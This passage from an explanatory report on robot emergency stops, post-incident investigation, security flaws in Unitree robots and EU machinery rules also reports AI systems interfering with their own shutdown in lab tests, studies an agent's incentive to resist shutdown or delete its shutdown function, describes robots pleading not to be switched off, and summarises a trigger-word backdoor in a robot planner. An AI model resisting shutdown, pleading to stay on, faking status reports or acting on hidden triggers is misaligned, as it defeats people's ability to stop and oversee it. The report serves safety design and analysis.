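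Some evidence also supports asking. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model predicted how another would respond to altered questions. Seeing the other model's explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of its wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help people make such predictions, although the benefit depends on how researchers alter the questions. The explanations therefore contain information about how a model tends to behave, even though any one of them may be wrong about a particular action.

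How an investigator asks a question can also affect how accurate the answer is. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edit to a text would change their decision, then made the edit and checked whether the decision changed. Larger models were right more often. One way of prompting produced edits that looked more like human reasoning but changed the decision less often. An investigator who presses a robot for a neat explanation may therefore get a less accurate one.

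### Checking the answer

The robot's answers can first be checked against its log. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a robot whose hand stopped short of a bowl and closed in the air. The language model directing the robot concluded that it couldn't grasp the bowl. When the model was given a log of events, which recorded that the hand had hit a surface on its way down, it tried from another direction and succeeded. Across all the tasks, adding such a log raised the success rate from 70.1% to 80.8%, and the full method, which also verified what the robot had learned, reached 86.9%.

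A match between the answer and the log proves little if the model read the log before answering, because it may have just repeated the log. Models can also rely too heavily on logs. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) tested models that judge a robot's progress from its camera images. A line of text stating that the task was complete strongly swayed Qwen but hardly affected Gemini. An investigator should therefore question the model before showing it the log, then compare its answer with the log.

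A robot with a recorded memory can still give wrong or inconsistent answers. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a robot that answers questions about its own past. It retrieved some events correctly but picked the wrong occasion for others, and one answer was 8 minutes off. When a user asked whether it had reached the fridge and then asked why not, its second answer was inconsistent with the first because it searched its memory separately for each question.

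A stronger check is to rerun the model on its saved inputs with one thing changed. Foutter and colleagues use the example of a car that changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason. If the tree was the cause, the model should keep the car in its lane when it is rerun after an image editor has removed the tree from the input.

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so one rerun isn't enough. Take an invented robot that dropped a cup and said it had seen a hand. Engineers run the saved model 100 times on the original image, and it releases the cup 90 times. They remove the hand from the image, and it releases the cup 88 times. The standard error of the difference is

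√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 100] ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points, so a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. The hand probably wasn't the main cause. If the second figure had been 10, the robot's answer would have had strong support. Engineers should also remove some irrelevant object and repeat the test, in case the editing itself disturbs the model.

They can test written reasoning in a similar way. Foutter and colleagues check five links:

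- the scene and the model's description of it
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the chosen manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the planned path
- the justification and the planned path

A single contradiction is enough to reject the explanation. The model could have chosen the path first and then written reasoning to fit it, so five matches don't prove the explanation. To test for this, engineers can replace "keep lane" with "turn right" in the saved reasoning and let the model continue. If the car still plans to go straight, the written decision wasn't controlling the plan.

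### When the live process matters

Engineers can run all these tests on a copy of the model weeks later, with the robot switched off, if the robot has saved the model's weights, its complete inputs and its settings. The inputs include the maker's hidden instructions, the conversation so far, the images and anything the model retrieved from a database. The settings include the software version and how much randomness the model uses.

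Each question to the live robot becomes part of its input and may influence the next answer, but with a copy, engineers can return to the same point and ask the same question 20 times. If 12 answers mention a hand and 8 mention a weak battery, neither explanation is dependable. Even 20 matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model may invent the same plausible reason every time.

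Keeping the process running matters when the robot has unsaved information. Many programs keep the recent conversation only in volatile memory, and some robots adjust their own settings as they work. People may also need the computer running to test the hardware, for instance by covering a camera to see whether its image changes. The best order is to save the model's inputs, copy the memory, and then ask questions.

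If the model runs in a data centre, it keeps running when the robot loses power, and stopping it takes a separate command to the service that runs it. After a motor cut, the robot may keep sending images, and the model may keep returning commands that the motors can't carry out. If someone switches the whole robot off, the model loses that robot's cameras but can still direct other machines connected to the same session.

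If the model is remote, the robot may have a record of what it sent and received, but the data centre's operator has the weights and possibly the model's reasoning. The operator may also replace the model with a newer version, which could answer the same inputs differently. Investigators should quickly ask the operator to keep the exact version and its records.

### People who had to switch off a talking robot

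A robot that can answer questions after its motors stop can also talk to the person who is about to switch off its computer. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) studied how people react. Each participant played a puzzle game for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat's face. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which gave either good or poor advice and was either polite or pushy.

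According to the instructions, switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When it was time for the participant to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on. The participant had to turn a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until it stopped.

| Average time to switch off | Pushy robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor advice | 11.8 s | 17.7 s |
| Good advice | 15.3 s | 34.5 s |

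All participants eventually switched the robot off. KAZU (2013) reported Bartneck's recollection that some argued with it or apologised to it first. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so nearly all the delay came before people touched the dial. The analysis covered only 38 people, with 8 in the slowest group and 11 in the fastest. Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results. Every robot begged, so the study can't show how much of the delay the begging caused.

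In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 participants planned a week and played a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot, then learned that they could switch it off if they liked. Of the 43 who heard the robot object and say it was scared, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection.

People who switched the robot off waited an average of 10.0 seconds if it objected and 4.7 seconds if it didn't. When it objected, they waited longer if it had earlier behaved like a machine (14.4 seconds) than if it had been chatty (6.2 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with the impression people had formed. Some who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others mentioned having a free choice or being afraid of doing something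 wrong.

Letting people choose whether to switch a robot off is a weak test of whether they would obey a stop procedure. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes a follow-up in which the experimenter explicitly told people to switch Nao off after the task. Nao then asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Of the 106 people, 35 (33%) left it on, and the average decision took 19.6 seconds. That share did not clearly differ between people who had supervised the robot and people who had worked with it as an equal. It is close to the 30% in the 2018 study, but this experiment had no comparison group in which the robot stayed silent.

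The times in the three studies aren't directly comparable. Bartneck and colleagues started timing at the instruction, so their figures include the robot's first plea. Horstmann and colleagues started timing after the objection and left out everyone who kept the robot on, while Őrsi and colleagues included them.

How the motors stop also affects people. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students switched off a robot arm that had appeared to watch them sort screws. When all its motors lost power at once, 17 of 20 students described the movement in negative terms, mostly as dying. When the arm folded itself up before losing power, only 3 of 20 did. Students also rated the folding arm as more likeable and more intelligent. The arm never spoke, so a sudden motor cut can upset people even if the robot doesn't plead with them.

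None of this shows that the robots had anything to lose, because hidden experimenters controlled the two talking robots and the arm. Bartneck and colleagues ask whether the astronaut who removes the memory of HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, commits murder or performs maintenance. They describe HAL as conscious, but note that it isn't a biological organism and that nobody knows whether it can grow or reproduce. They leave the question open because there is no agreed definition of life. Their question is about switching off the computer, which cutting motor power alone doesn't do.

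### Should a stopped robot keep its voice?

The experiments are probably weak evidence of how people behave when they first press an emergency stop, because the robots were small and harmless and nobody was in danger. A worker who sees a robot's arm about to hit a colleague is unlikely to let the robot finish speaking before pressing the button.

The experiments are much more relevant once the motors are off, because a person then faces a harmless robot that can talk, as the participants did, and has to decide whether to switch off its computer. If about a third of people leave it on when it objects, a procedure that relies on someone to complete the shutdown will often fail. A plea could also persuade someone to restore motor power before anybody has found the fault. A language model can produce such a plea without any intent to deceive, simply because its training text contains many.

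In the safest design, the robot stops speaking spontaneously when its motors lose power, and it answers questions on a screen or in short, factual sentences. It may still need to warn people, for example, that a joint could drop. The control that switches off the computer should not depend on the speech program, and the procedure should name the person who decides when to use that control.

Saving the robot's memory first may make that decision easier. In Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, Bartneck says people hesitate particularly when the robot would lose its memory or personality. A message that the memory is safely stored would remove that reason to hesitate, although none of these experiments tested such a message.

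## When the robot's own computer cannot be trusted

If an intruder controls the robot's software, or the software pursues a goal nobody intended, the computer might keep the motors running after someone presses the shutdown button. Once the motors have stopped, the computer can still use the cameras, microphones and radio. If the robot can talk, its speech can at most persuade someone to leave the computer on.

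### Stops that pass through the computer

In December 2025, a security researcher took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist. The robot stopped responding to its controller after about a minute, then rushed at the journalist on the researcher's command, swinging its fist (Qiao, 2025, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*).

Qiao doesn't mention anyone trying an emergency stop. But the operator of a Unitree G1 triggers the stop with buttons on the remote control, so a G1 that ignores its remote would presumably ignore the stop too. The researcher's team, from the security company Darknavy, also found that outsiders could take over the radio link between a G1 and its remote. According to heise online's *39C3*, Unitree replied that only the next generation of hardware can fix this.

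The effect of a hijacked computer depends on the path the stop signal takes.

| Path of the stop | Example | What a hijacked computer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control, robot's software, motors | Unitree G1 | Ignore the stop |
| Safety controller, radio, robot's software, motors | G1 in the Siemens cell | Ignore the stop, even if everything outside the robot works |
| Button, relay or switch, motor supply | Spot's lockout button | Nothing, if it can't reconnect the supply |

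Software limits on speed and force have the same weakness. IBTimes UK's *Watch researchers 'easily' hack popular robot to violently stab a tomato* reports that the security firm IOActive found flaws that could let intruders disable the safety settings of collaborative robots, which work beside people.

The software can also go wrong without an intruder. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that he and his colleagues used only text prompts to get several AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. He argues for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. In laboratory tests, some AI systems have interfered with their own shutdown.

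### Independence, redundancy and monitoring

A stop is independent of the main computer if nothing the computer does can block or undo it. A designer can check this by assuming the computer sends the worst possible signal on every wire it controls. The stop passes if the button still cuts motor power and the power stays off until someone resets it by hand.

Redundancy protects against worn parts. Suppose a relay fails to open once in 10,000 presses. With two relays in series, both must fail, which would happen once in 100 million presses if the failures were unrelated. If 5% of failures affect both relays, for example because of the same overheated cabinet, the chance that neither opens is about

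0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶

or once in 200,000 presses. The shared causes matter far more than the coincidences. Two software checks on the same computer share an even worse weakness, because an intruder who controls that computer can switch off both. A second channel helps against an intruder only if the intruder can't reach it.

Monitoring shows whether the shutdown cut motor power. Some contactors have an extra set of contacts, mechanically linked to the main ones, that signals to a safety controller whether the main contacts opened. The result should not appear only on a screen that the main computer controls, because a hijacked computer could display "motors off" while the motors still have power. A lamp wired to the motor side of the contactor can show whether power is still reaching the motors without relying on software.

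A shutdown that doesn't depend on the robot's computer is harder to build for a humanoid, which needs the computer to sit down safely. One compromise is a version of Spot's second timeout that runs outside the computer. But a hijacked G1 at its top speed of 2 metres per second could cover 6 metres in 3 seconds. People therefore also need a way to cut the power immediately, and they should use it if they think someone has taken over the robot, even though the robot will fall.

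### What a hijacked Unitree robot could still do

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on several Unitree robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw let intruders take full control of the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the flaw's severity 7.3 out of 10.

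An infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over. Cutting its motor power wouldn't prevent this, because the radio runs on the computer's supply. The infected robot would stay where it was, but healthy robots could walk into its range.

Intruders could also spy on people through the older Go1 quadruped. A separate flaw let anyone who found a public web interface watch live images from the robot's cameras without logging in, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

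The evidence about the G1 is less clear. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the robot sent a status report to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its user. The reports included battery temperatures, the torque at every joint and a list of running services. The researchers also saw camera and microphone data moving between programs inside the robot, but couldn't confirm that it left the robot.

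Their figures leave a gap. Each status report was about 4.6 kilobytes, but they give the traffic on one connection as about 1.03 megabits per second. If that rate were constant, the robot would send

1.03 × 300 ÷ 8 ≈ 39 MB

between two reports, more than 8,000 times the size of one report. The rate may describe a short burst, or the robot may have sent other data. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it neither proves nor rules out that the G1 sent video.

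The status reports could also help investigators, because deleting the files on a hacked robot doesn't delete the copies on the maker's servers. An investigator could ask Unitree for the joint torques and battery temperatures from the last report before an accident, although up to five minutes of data before the accident could be missing.

### How Unitree responded

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, and the researchers published the flaw in September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

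Unitree responded better to flaws that became public in August 2026. The researcher Olivier Laflamme found two further ways to take full control of a G1, one over Bluetooth. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Unitree fixed the cloud service part of the problem within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. Laflamme warned that an intruder could spy through the cameras and microphones, tamper with movement and disable collision detection. He also showed that the attack could spread from one robot to another, but tested this on only two robots in the same room.

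The fix was incomplete. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the Bluetooth attack could reach the computer that controls the robot's walking, and that no firmware release with a fix had been confirmed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable, so an owner can't assume that an updated G1 is safe.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, finds large differences in security between makers and reports that Spot is widely treated as the benchmark. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, however, call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their ranking is hard to rely on because they credit the G1 with having no secret keys built into its software, yet describe such keys in the same paper.

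### A planner with a hidden trigger

An intruder can also tamper with a robot's training and leave no hostile program running. *MuTRAP*, by Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), describes a laboratory demonstration in which a hacked UR5e arm on a wheeled base attacked a toy hand with a toy knife. In October 2026, Koetsier's *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* reported on the research, which was shared at the IROS robotics conference. The article said the robot had attacked a "human" hand with a knife, and its headline suggested that the robot was a humanoid.

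The robot used a language model to turn instructions into a list of actions. The researchers left the model unchanged and hid the harmful behaviour in a small set of added parameters that adapted the model to household tasks. The robot planned normally until an instruction contained a trigger word.

In tests on seven language models, the trigger produced the harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without it, the models avoided harmful plans at least 99.4% of the time. These figures measure written plans, and the paper gives no success rate for the physical robot. It leaves defences to future work.

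A button that cuts motor power would stop this arm whatever its plan. The difficulty comes afterwards, because the robot would probably pass an ordinary test and go back to work. Investigators should therefore keep the added parameters, which survive a power cut. For one of the models tested, Llama-2-7B, they consist of 64 blocks of 4,096 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, that is

64 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 MB

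The instruction that set off the behaviour matters just as much, and it may exist only in volatile memory.

### Logs after a break-in

An intruder with full control of a computer can delete its logs. The published accounts of the Unitree flaws describe no such case, but that level of access would allow it. *Accountability of Things* (2023), a paper on tamper-evident records for smart devices, says its method can't stop an intruder from deleting everything but does make the deletion obvious.

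A common method links the records in a chain. The robot computes a short code, called a digest, from each record and the digest before it:

digest(n) = H(digest(n − 1), record(n))

The robot can compute a digest of each log record and the previous digest, using a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same result. Changing or removing an old record then changes every later digest. If the robot regularly sends its latest digest to another machine, an investigator can check the log against that copy. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), on robots directed by language models, uses such a chain to detect altered, deleted and reordered records. The chain can't show that the robot recorded every event.

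Records can also be sealed locally. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a system that uses a long secret key held in a separate hardware module. The module tracks how much of the key the log has used, so an intruder who alters the log can't hide the change.

Neither method makes records written after a break-in trustworthy. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system can protect what it recorded earlier, but an intruder can make it record anything afterwards. Suppose a robot sends out a digest every 10 minutes, most recently at 14:00, and an intruder takes over at 14:07. The digests protect the records up to 14:00, but the intruder could rewrite the next seven minutes and invent everything after that. If an accident happens at 14:30, the robot's log of it proves little, and investigators need an outside camera or a separate recorder.

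### What each countermeasure costs

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated Wi-Fi, with Bluetooth off | Contact with the internet and passing robots | The maker's remote help and automatic updates |
| All radios off | Spying from a distance, spread and remote commands | Remote diagnosis, radio-controlled stops and digests sent elsewhere |
| Storage locked | Deleted or overwritten files | Later records |
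| Battery disconnected | Everything the computer could do | Volatile memory, including encryption keys |

Mayoral-Vilches recommended the first measure to Unitree owners in 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum. This measure suits a robot in daily use because an engineer in the same building can still connect to it, but the owner has to install security updates by hand.

Turning off every radio makes more sense after an accident. Someone should cut the motor power first, since the remote control may be the only way to stop the robot. A hijacked robot needs a physical switch for its radios, or people have to put it in a shielded room, because the intruder can undo a software setting and turn the radios back on.

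An intruder who controls the robot's computer can reverse a software lock on its storage, but not a physical write-protect switch. The switch also stops the computer from saving new records to the protected disk. These can go to a second disk, though programs that can't write to their usual files may crash.

If people can isolate the robot, they should usually keep the computer on and copy its memory. They should treat the copy with caution, because an intruder who controls the operating system could falsify the output of a copying tool running on that computer. If they can't isolate the robot and it could infect other robots or spy on people, they should disconnect the battery, even though this loses the contents of memory.

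### When the battery is damaged

A damaged battery can make disconnection urgent even if nobody has hacked the robot. Most mobile robots use lithium-ion batteries. A crushed or punctured cell can short-circuit internally, heat up and ignite its neighbours. The invented 400 watt-hour battery from earlier, half full, stores

200 Wh × 3,600 = 720,000 joules

which is about 1,500 times the energy released when the invented 70-kilogram robot falls from standing.

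Fully disconnecting the battery is the right choice if it has been dented, pierced, soaked or exposed to fire, or if it is swelling, leaking or unusually warm, provided someone can reach the connector safely. Disconnection stops the computer from drawing current and removes the risk of a short circuit in the robot's damaged wiring, but it can't stop a short circuit inside a cell. If the battery is smoking, hissing or heating quickly, people should move away and call the fire service, even if the computer's memory has not been copied.

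The running computer can help people notice the risk of a battery fire, since robots such as the G1 measure the voltage and temperature of their batteries. But a hijacked computer could report normal readings for a failing battery, so a thermal camera is a better check. An external supply can power the computer and preserve its memory, but it could start a fire if it also charges a damaged battery.

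### A machine that accepts being switched off

Researchers who study advanced AI have asked for a machine that stops acting and suspends itself to disk when someone presses a button. Operating systems already have a command for suspending to disk, but Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why a machine might have an incentive not to carry it out.

Suppose an advanced agent chooses whatever actions it expects to produce the most paperclips. It expects to make fewer if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist, even if it has no wish to survive. If it can change its own program, it also has a reason to remove the shutdown function.

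Programmers could give the agent two goals, one for normal work and one for shutting down after someone presses the button. If, for example, the agent expected a score of 100 for continuing to work and 20 for shutting down properly, it would have a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down scored 200, it would have a reason to press the button itself or get someone else to do it.

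Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that makes the two outcomes equal:

correction = best expected working score − best expected shutdown score

Here it is 100 − 20 = 80. The agent expects 100 either way and seems to have no reason to interfere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found a flaw in the correction. If the agent recalculates it, the agent loses nothing by making itself impossible to shut down. For example, if the agent deletes its shutdown function and its shutdown score falls from 20 to 0, the correction rises from 80 to 100 and the total stays at 100.

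Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied a simpler case, in which a learning agent can't change its own program. Q-learning, a standard method, assumes that the agent will always take the best available action next, so interruptions don't teach it to avoid the places where they happen. Sarsa, another standard method, learns from what actually happened, so a robot trained with it might start avoiding a corridor where people often stop it. Armstrong and Orseau found that a small change to Sarsa fixes this, but the result doesn't cover agents that can rewrite themselves, a wider problem that Arbital describes as open.

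An independent relay can give today's robots a reliable stop because it cuts motor power whether or not the computer cooperates. But someone has to press the button first, and a robot that resists shutdown could keep people away from it. A computer that stays on could also falsely report that it has suspended itself. Someone can check that report by measuring the current the computer draws.

### When a robot loses permission partway through a task

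People sometimes withdraw a robot's permission to act even though nothing is broken and nobody is in danger. In November 2026, Gill-Lakhowal proposed in *Physical AI Safety* that industrial teams define approved exit states for such cases, meaning the conditions a robot should end in if it loses permission during an action. For example, a robot that is pouring molten metal might have to tilt the ladle back before it stops.

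Gill-Lakhowal notes that existing standards may already define some of these exits. PackML defines operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88 covers batch processes. Engineers should check whether those definitions cover every action. They should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit and what the robot was allowed to do at each moment.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) also separates losing permission from physically stopping. This matters most when a robot is holding a person. A robot lifting a patient out of a wheelchair may lose its permission to continue, but it shouldn't freeze with the patient in the air. In this scheme, a collision, excessive force or a sudden move outside the permitted area always triggers a safe transition, while a gradual change in the surroundings leads to a new certification.

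A simulated excavator shows why a robot has to keep checking that it still has permission to act. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), the site closed 2.8 seconds after the excavator received an order to dump its load. A version that checked permission only at the start still dumped 1.23 cubic metres, or about two tonnes of ordinary soil. Another version, which kept checking, detected the closure at its next control step and stopped. However, the simulation paused the excavator while the software worked out how to stop it. A real excavator would keep moving during that time, so its software would need to plan the stop in advance.

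Commands issued before a stop must not restart the robot either. *NavGPT-3* (2026), on robot navigation, gives each permission to move a version number and attaches that number to every command issued under it. If a command carries version 7 and a stop has raised the current version to 8, the robot rejects the command. An obstacle or a timeout can trigger a stop without waiting for the language model that plans the route, and the robot then needs a new permission to move again. This protects against a slow or mistaken planner, but an intruder who controls the whole computer could change the version number. The robot therefore still needs an independent motor cut for when it fails to reach its exit state in time.

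Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. The number of tests matters. If a robot lacks a safe exit during 2% of its work cycle, the chance that *n* random tests find the gap is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 64% for 50 tests and 95% for 150. Engineers who already know the risky moments, such as when a gripper opens or a load changes hands, can find the gap sooner by testing those directly.

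## What laws and standards require of stops and records

Gill-Lakhowal's approved exits are only a proposal, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is binding on makers that sell robots in Europe. It sets rules for how machines must stop and what they must record. According to Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026), it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

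The regulation would cover a humanoid sold to a warehouse. It excludes most motor vehicles, so it would not have covered the Cruise robotaxi even in Europe. It also excludes machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. That might exempt a robot like the PR2, though probably not one kept in the same laboratory for ten years.

### Three kinds of stop

| Stop | Power to the actuators | Main condition |
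|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | Must go off once the machine or its dangerous functions have stopped | The stop control has priority over the start controls |
| Operational stop | May stay on | The machine must monitor and maintain the stop |
| Emergency stop | Not specified | The dangerous process must stop as quickly as possible without creating additional risks |

None of the three requires the computer to lose power. The rule for a normal stop concerns only the energy supply to the actuators.

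The emergency stop rule allows for robots that can't safely go limp. Where necessary, the device must trigger "certain safeguard movements" or let someone trigger them, and sitting or kneeling could count as such a movement. The ban on additional risks is also a reason not to use a stop that drops a humanoid on somebody. The regulation's rule on resetting the device matches ISO's.

A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. The maker of a humanoid robot might claim this exception because cutting the power makes the robot fall. The claim would be weak, since a stop that makes the robot stand still at least prevents it from walking into someone.

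When machines are designed to work together, their stop controls must also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. In the Siemens cell, for example, the robot's emergency stop would also have to stop the conveyor if the conveyor could injure someone.

### Why a robot's legs may fall under a different rule

Under the regulation's extra requirements for mobile machines, the section on stopping "does not apply to the travelling function". This exception makes sense for a forklift, which has brakes and a driver. A humanoid, however, uses its legs both to travel and to stay upright. If its legs count as part of the travelling function, the requirement to cut actuator power after a normal stop may not apply to them, and the robot could stay standing with its leg motors on. The requirement would still apply to its arms.

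Other requirements apply to travel. A mobile machine must be able to slow down, stop and stay still safely under all the loads, speeds and slopes for which its maker approves it. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately in any of these cases:

- the driver loses control
- the machine receives a stop signal
- the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part
- no validation signal arrives within a specified time

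The last case describes Spot's check-ins and the watchdog in the Siemens cell. The regulation doesn't set the time limit, so a maker has to choose one and justify it in the risk assessment. The 18-hour timeout that Spot's software once allowed would be hard to justify near people. Spot's option to walk back along its route after losing contact would also be hard to reconcile with an immediate stop, unless the robot counted as autonomous rather than remote-controlled at that moment.

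Autonomous mobile machines need a guarded, enclosed zone, sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. Where relevant, they also need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. A supervisor can do little with a robot whose computer and radio are off, so this arrangement works best if both stay on after motor power is cut.

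### When the power fails without warning

A power failure must not create a hazardous situation, and no moving part or held object may fall. An arm with brakes on every joint can meet this requirement if its gripper also keeps its hold, but a standing humanoid can't, because it collapses when its battery dies. When the state of the art can't fully meet an objective, the regulation's general principles require the maker to come as close to it as possible.

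A small reserve battery would bring a humanoid closer. Suppose kneeling takes 3 seconds and the robot draws 1,000 watts while it kneels, both invented figures. The energy needed is

1,000 W × 3 s = 3,000 joules ≈ 0.8 watt-hours

or about 0.2% of the invented 400 watt-hour battery used earlier. The reserve would have to deliver a high current and connect to the motors separately from the main battery. It wouldn't help if the motor drives or the balance software had failed.

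### Permission to keep the computer on

Besides emergency stops, the European Union requires machines to have isolators, which disconnect them from all energy sources so that people can work on them safely. The isolators must be lockable if reconnection could endanger anyone.

The regulation then makes an exception for circuits that need to stay connected, for example to hold parts, "to protect information" or to light the interior. This is the closest it comes to describing a robot whose computer keeps running after its motors lose power. It does not require the computer to stay on, but allows it, even during maintenance, if the maker takes special steps to protect the people doing the work.

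The American workplace rule on hazardous energy, known as lockout/tagout, also distinguishes stopping a machine from isolating it from its energy sources. Before servicing a machine, workers must lock a device that physically blocks the energy, and a push button does not qualify. Pressing the emergency stop is therefore not enough, in either place, for a technician to reach into an arm's wiring.

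Two other European requirements are easier to meet with the computer on. Automated machines must have a connection for diagnostic equipment, which is of little use if nothing inside the machine is running. A machine must also be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation "at all times in an easily accessible form". Taken literally, that includes the period after an emergency stop. A robot could show the software version on a screen if its computer were still running, but would need another way to provide it if all power were cut.

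The technical standards leave makers the same freedom. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, and IEC 60204-1 deal with the actuators, and ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, uses the same stop categories. None of them requires a robot's computer to lose power in an emergency stop or to stay on afterwards. A maker may keep the computer on, as Epson does, or cut power to everything with one contactor, as in the Levio exoskeleton. If the computer performs a safety function, such as keeping a humanoid upright, it has to stay on for as long as that function is needed.

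### Faults and deliberate attacks

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by outsiders to cause a hazardous situation. Faults in the hardware or logic must not cause a hazardous situation either. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

These requirements are a problem for any robot whose only stop runs through its main software. Researchers published flaws in Unitree robots in 2025 and 2026, so a maker could hardly argue now that a takeover by radio was unforeseeable. A motor cut that works without the main computer would be the clearest way to comply. A humanoid's maker would also have to deal with the resulting fall, which the same regulation requires it to prevent.

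Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. This applies to the Bluetooth connection owners use to set up a robot and to an investigator's laptop. The machine must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. If an investigator changes a setting on a live robot, the robot should therefore record the change.

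### Which records a maker must provide for

| Record | Machines covered | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of interventions in the software and changes to it or its configuration | All | None given |
| Log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine's sale or first use | All | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | Those with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

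The second and third records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that has made a reasoned request that the machine complies with the safety requirements. These provisions give an injured worker or an independent investigator no right to read the records. Either might still obtain the data through a court or a separate accident inquiry, but the maker could dispute access, as Tesla did over its collision snapshot.

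The third record covers only systems that perform a safety function, such as a program that detects people and stops the robot. A language model that decides which cup to pick up need not leave a record if it has no safety function. A robot that keeps learning at work is presumably "self-evolving", but it isn't clear whether the term also covers the many robots that use a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that manufacturers consider the meaning of the term unsettled.

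A year of decisions need not take up much space. Suppose a person detector makes 50 decisions a second, each record takes 200 bytes, and the robot works 2,000 hours a year:

200 bytes × 50 × 3,600 × 2,000 = 72 GB

If the robot also kept the 20 megabytes per second from the earlier example, it would need 144 terabytes of storage. Makers will therefore be tempted to keep the decisions and discard the images they were based on. An authority could then see that the detector had found nobody, but engineers couldn't rerun the network to find out why. The regulation requires data on the "decision-making process" but doesn't specify whether this includes the inputs.

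The retention periods are short compared with some investigations. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case recovered the snapshot five and a half years after the crash, but a factory robot's decision data could lawfully be deleted after one year. The five-year period starts with each upload of safety software, so if a robot has run the same software for six years, the record of who installed it may no longer exist.

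Under these rules, storing data reliably matters more than keeping the computer running. If a stop cuts power to everything, the robot must already have written the required data to permanent storage or sent it elsewhere. If the computer stays on for a few seconds, it can finish saving or sending the data then. The regulation does not require makers to preserve volatile memory or to install a recorder as broad as the ethical black box.

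### Manufacturers asked for more time

In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to delay the rules on tampering and the five-year log until 11 December 2027. CECIMO, which represents machine tool makers, and several other industry groups wanted the rules to start at the same time as the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products.

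The groups argued that the relevant technical standards would not arrive until late 2026. IBF Solutions reports that they estimated the cost of compliance at more than a million euros for each platform architecture, and at up to five million for some manufacturers. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay, arguing that manufacturers had known about the dangers of remote access since the 2006 directive and that those who had not prepared would not do so if given more time.

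Both sides have a point, since the danger is old, but a small manufacturer without an agreed standard has to decide for itself what protection is adequate and then defend that decision. In an earlier version of the request, the groups also asked for a delay of at least two years for independent checks of safety functions that use machine learning, but they dropped that part in 2026.

The delay does not appear to have happened. Certifico's list of amendments up to August 2026 contains no change to the starting date of these rules. The Swedish research institute RISE still gives 20 January 2027 as the regulation's starting date in its *Webinar*, which also mentions the regulation's stricter cybersecurity requirements.

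### From kill switches to the AI Act

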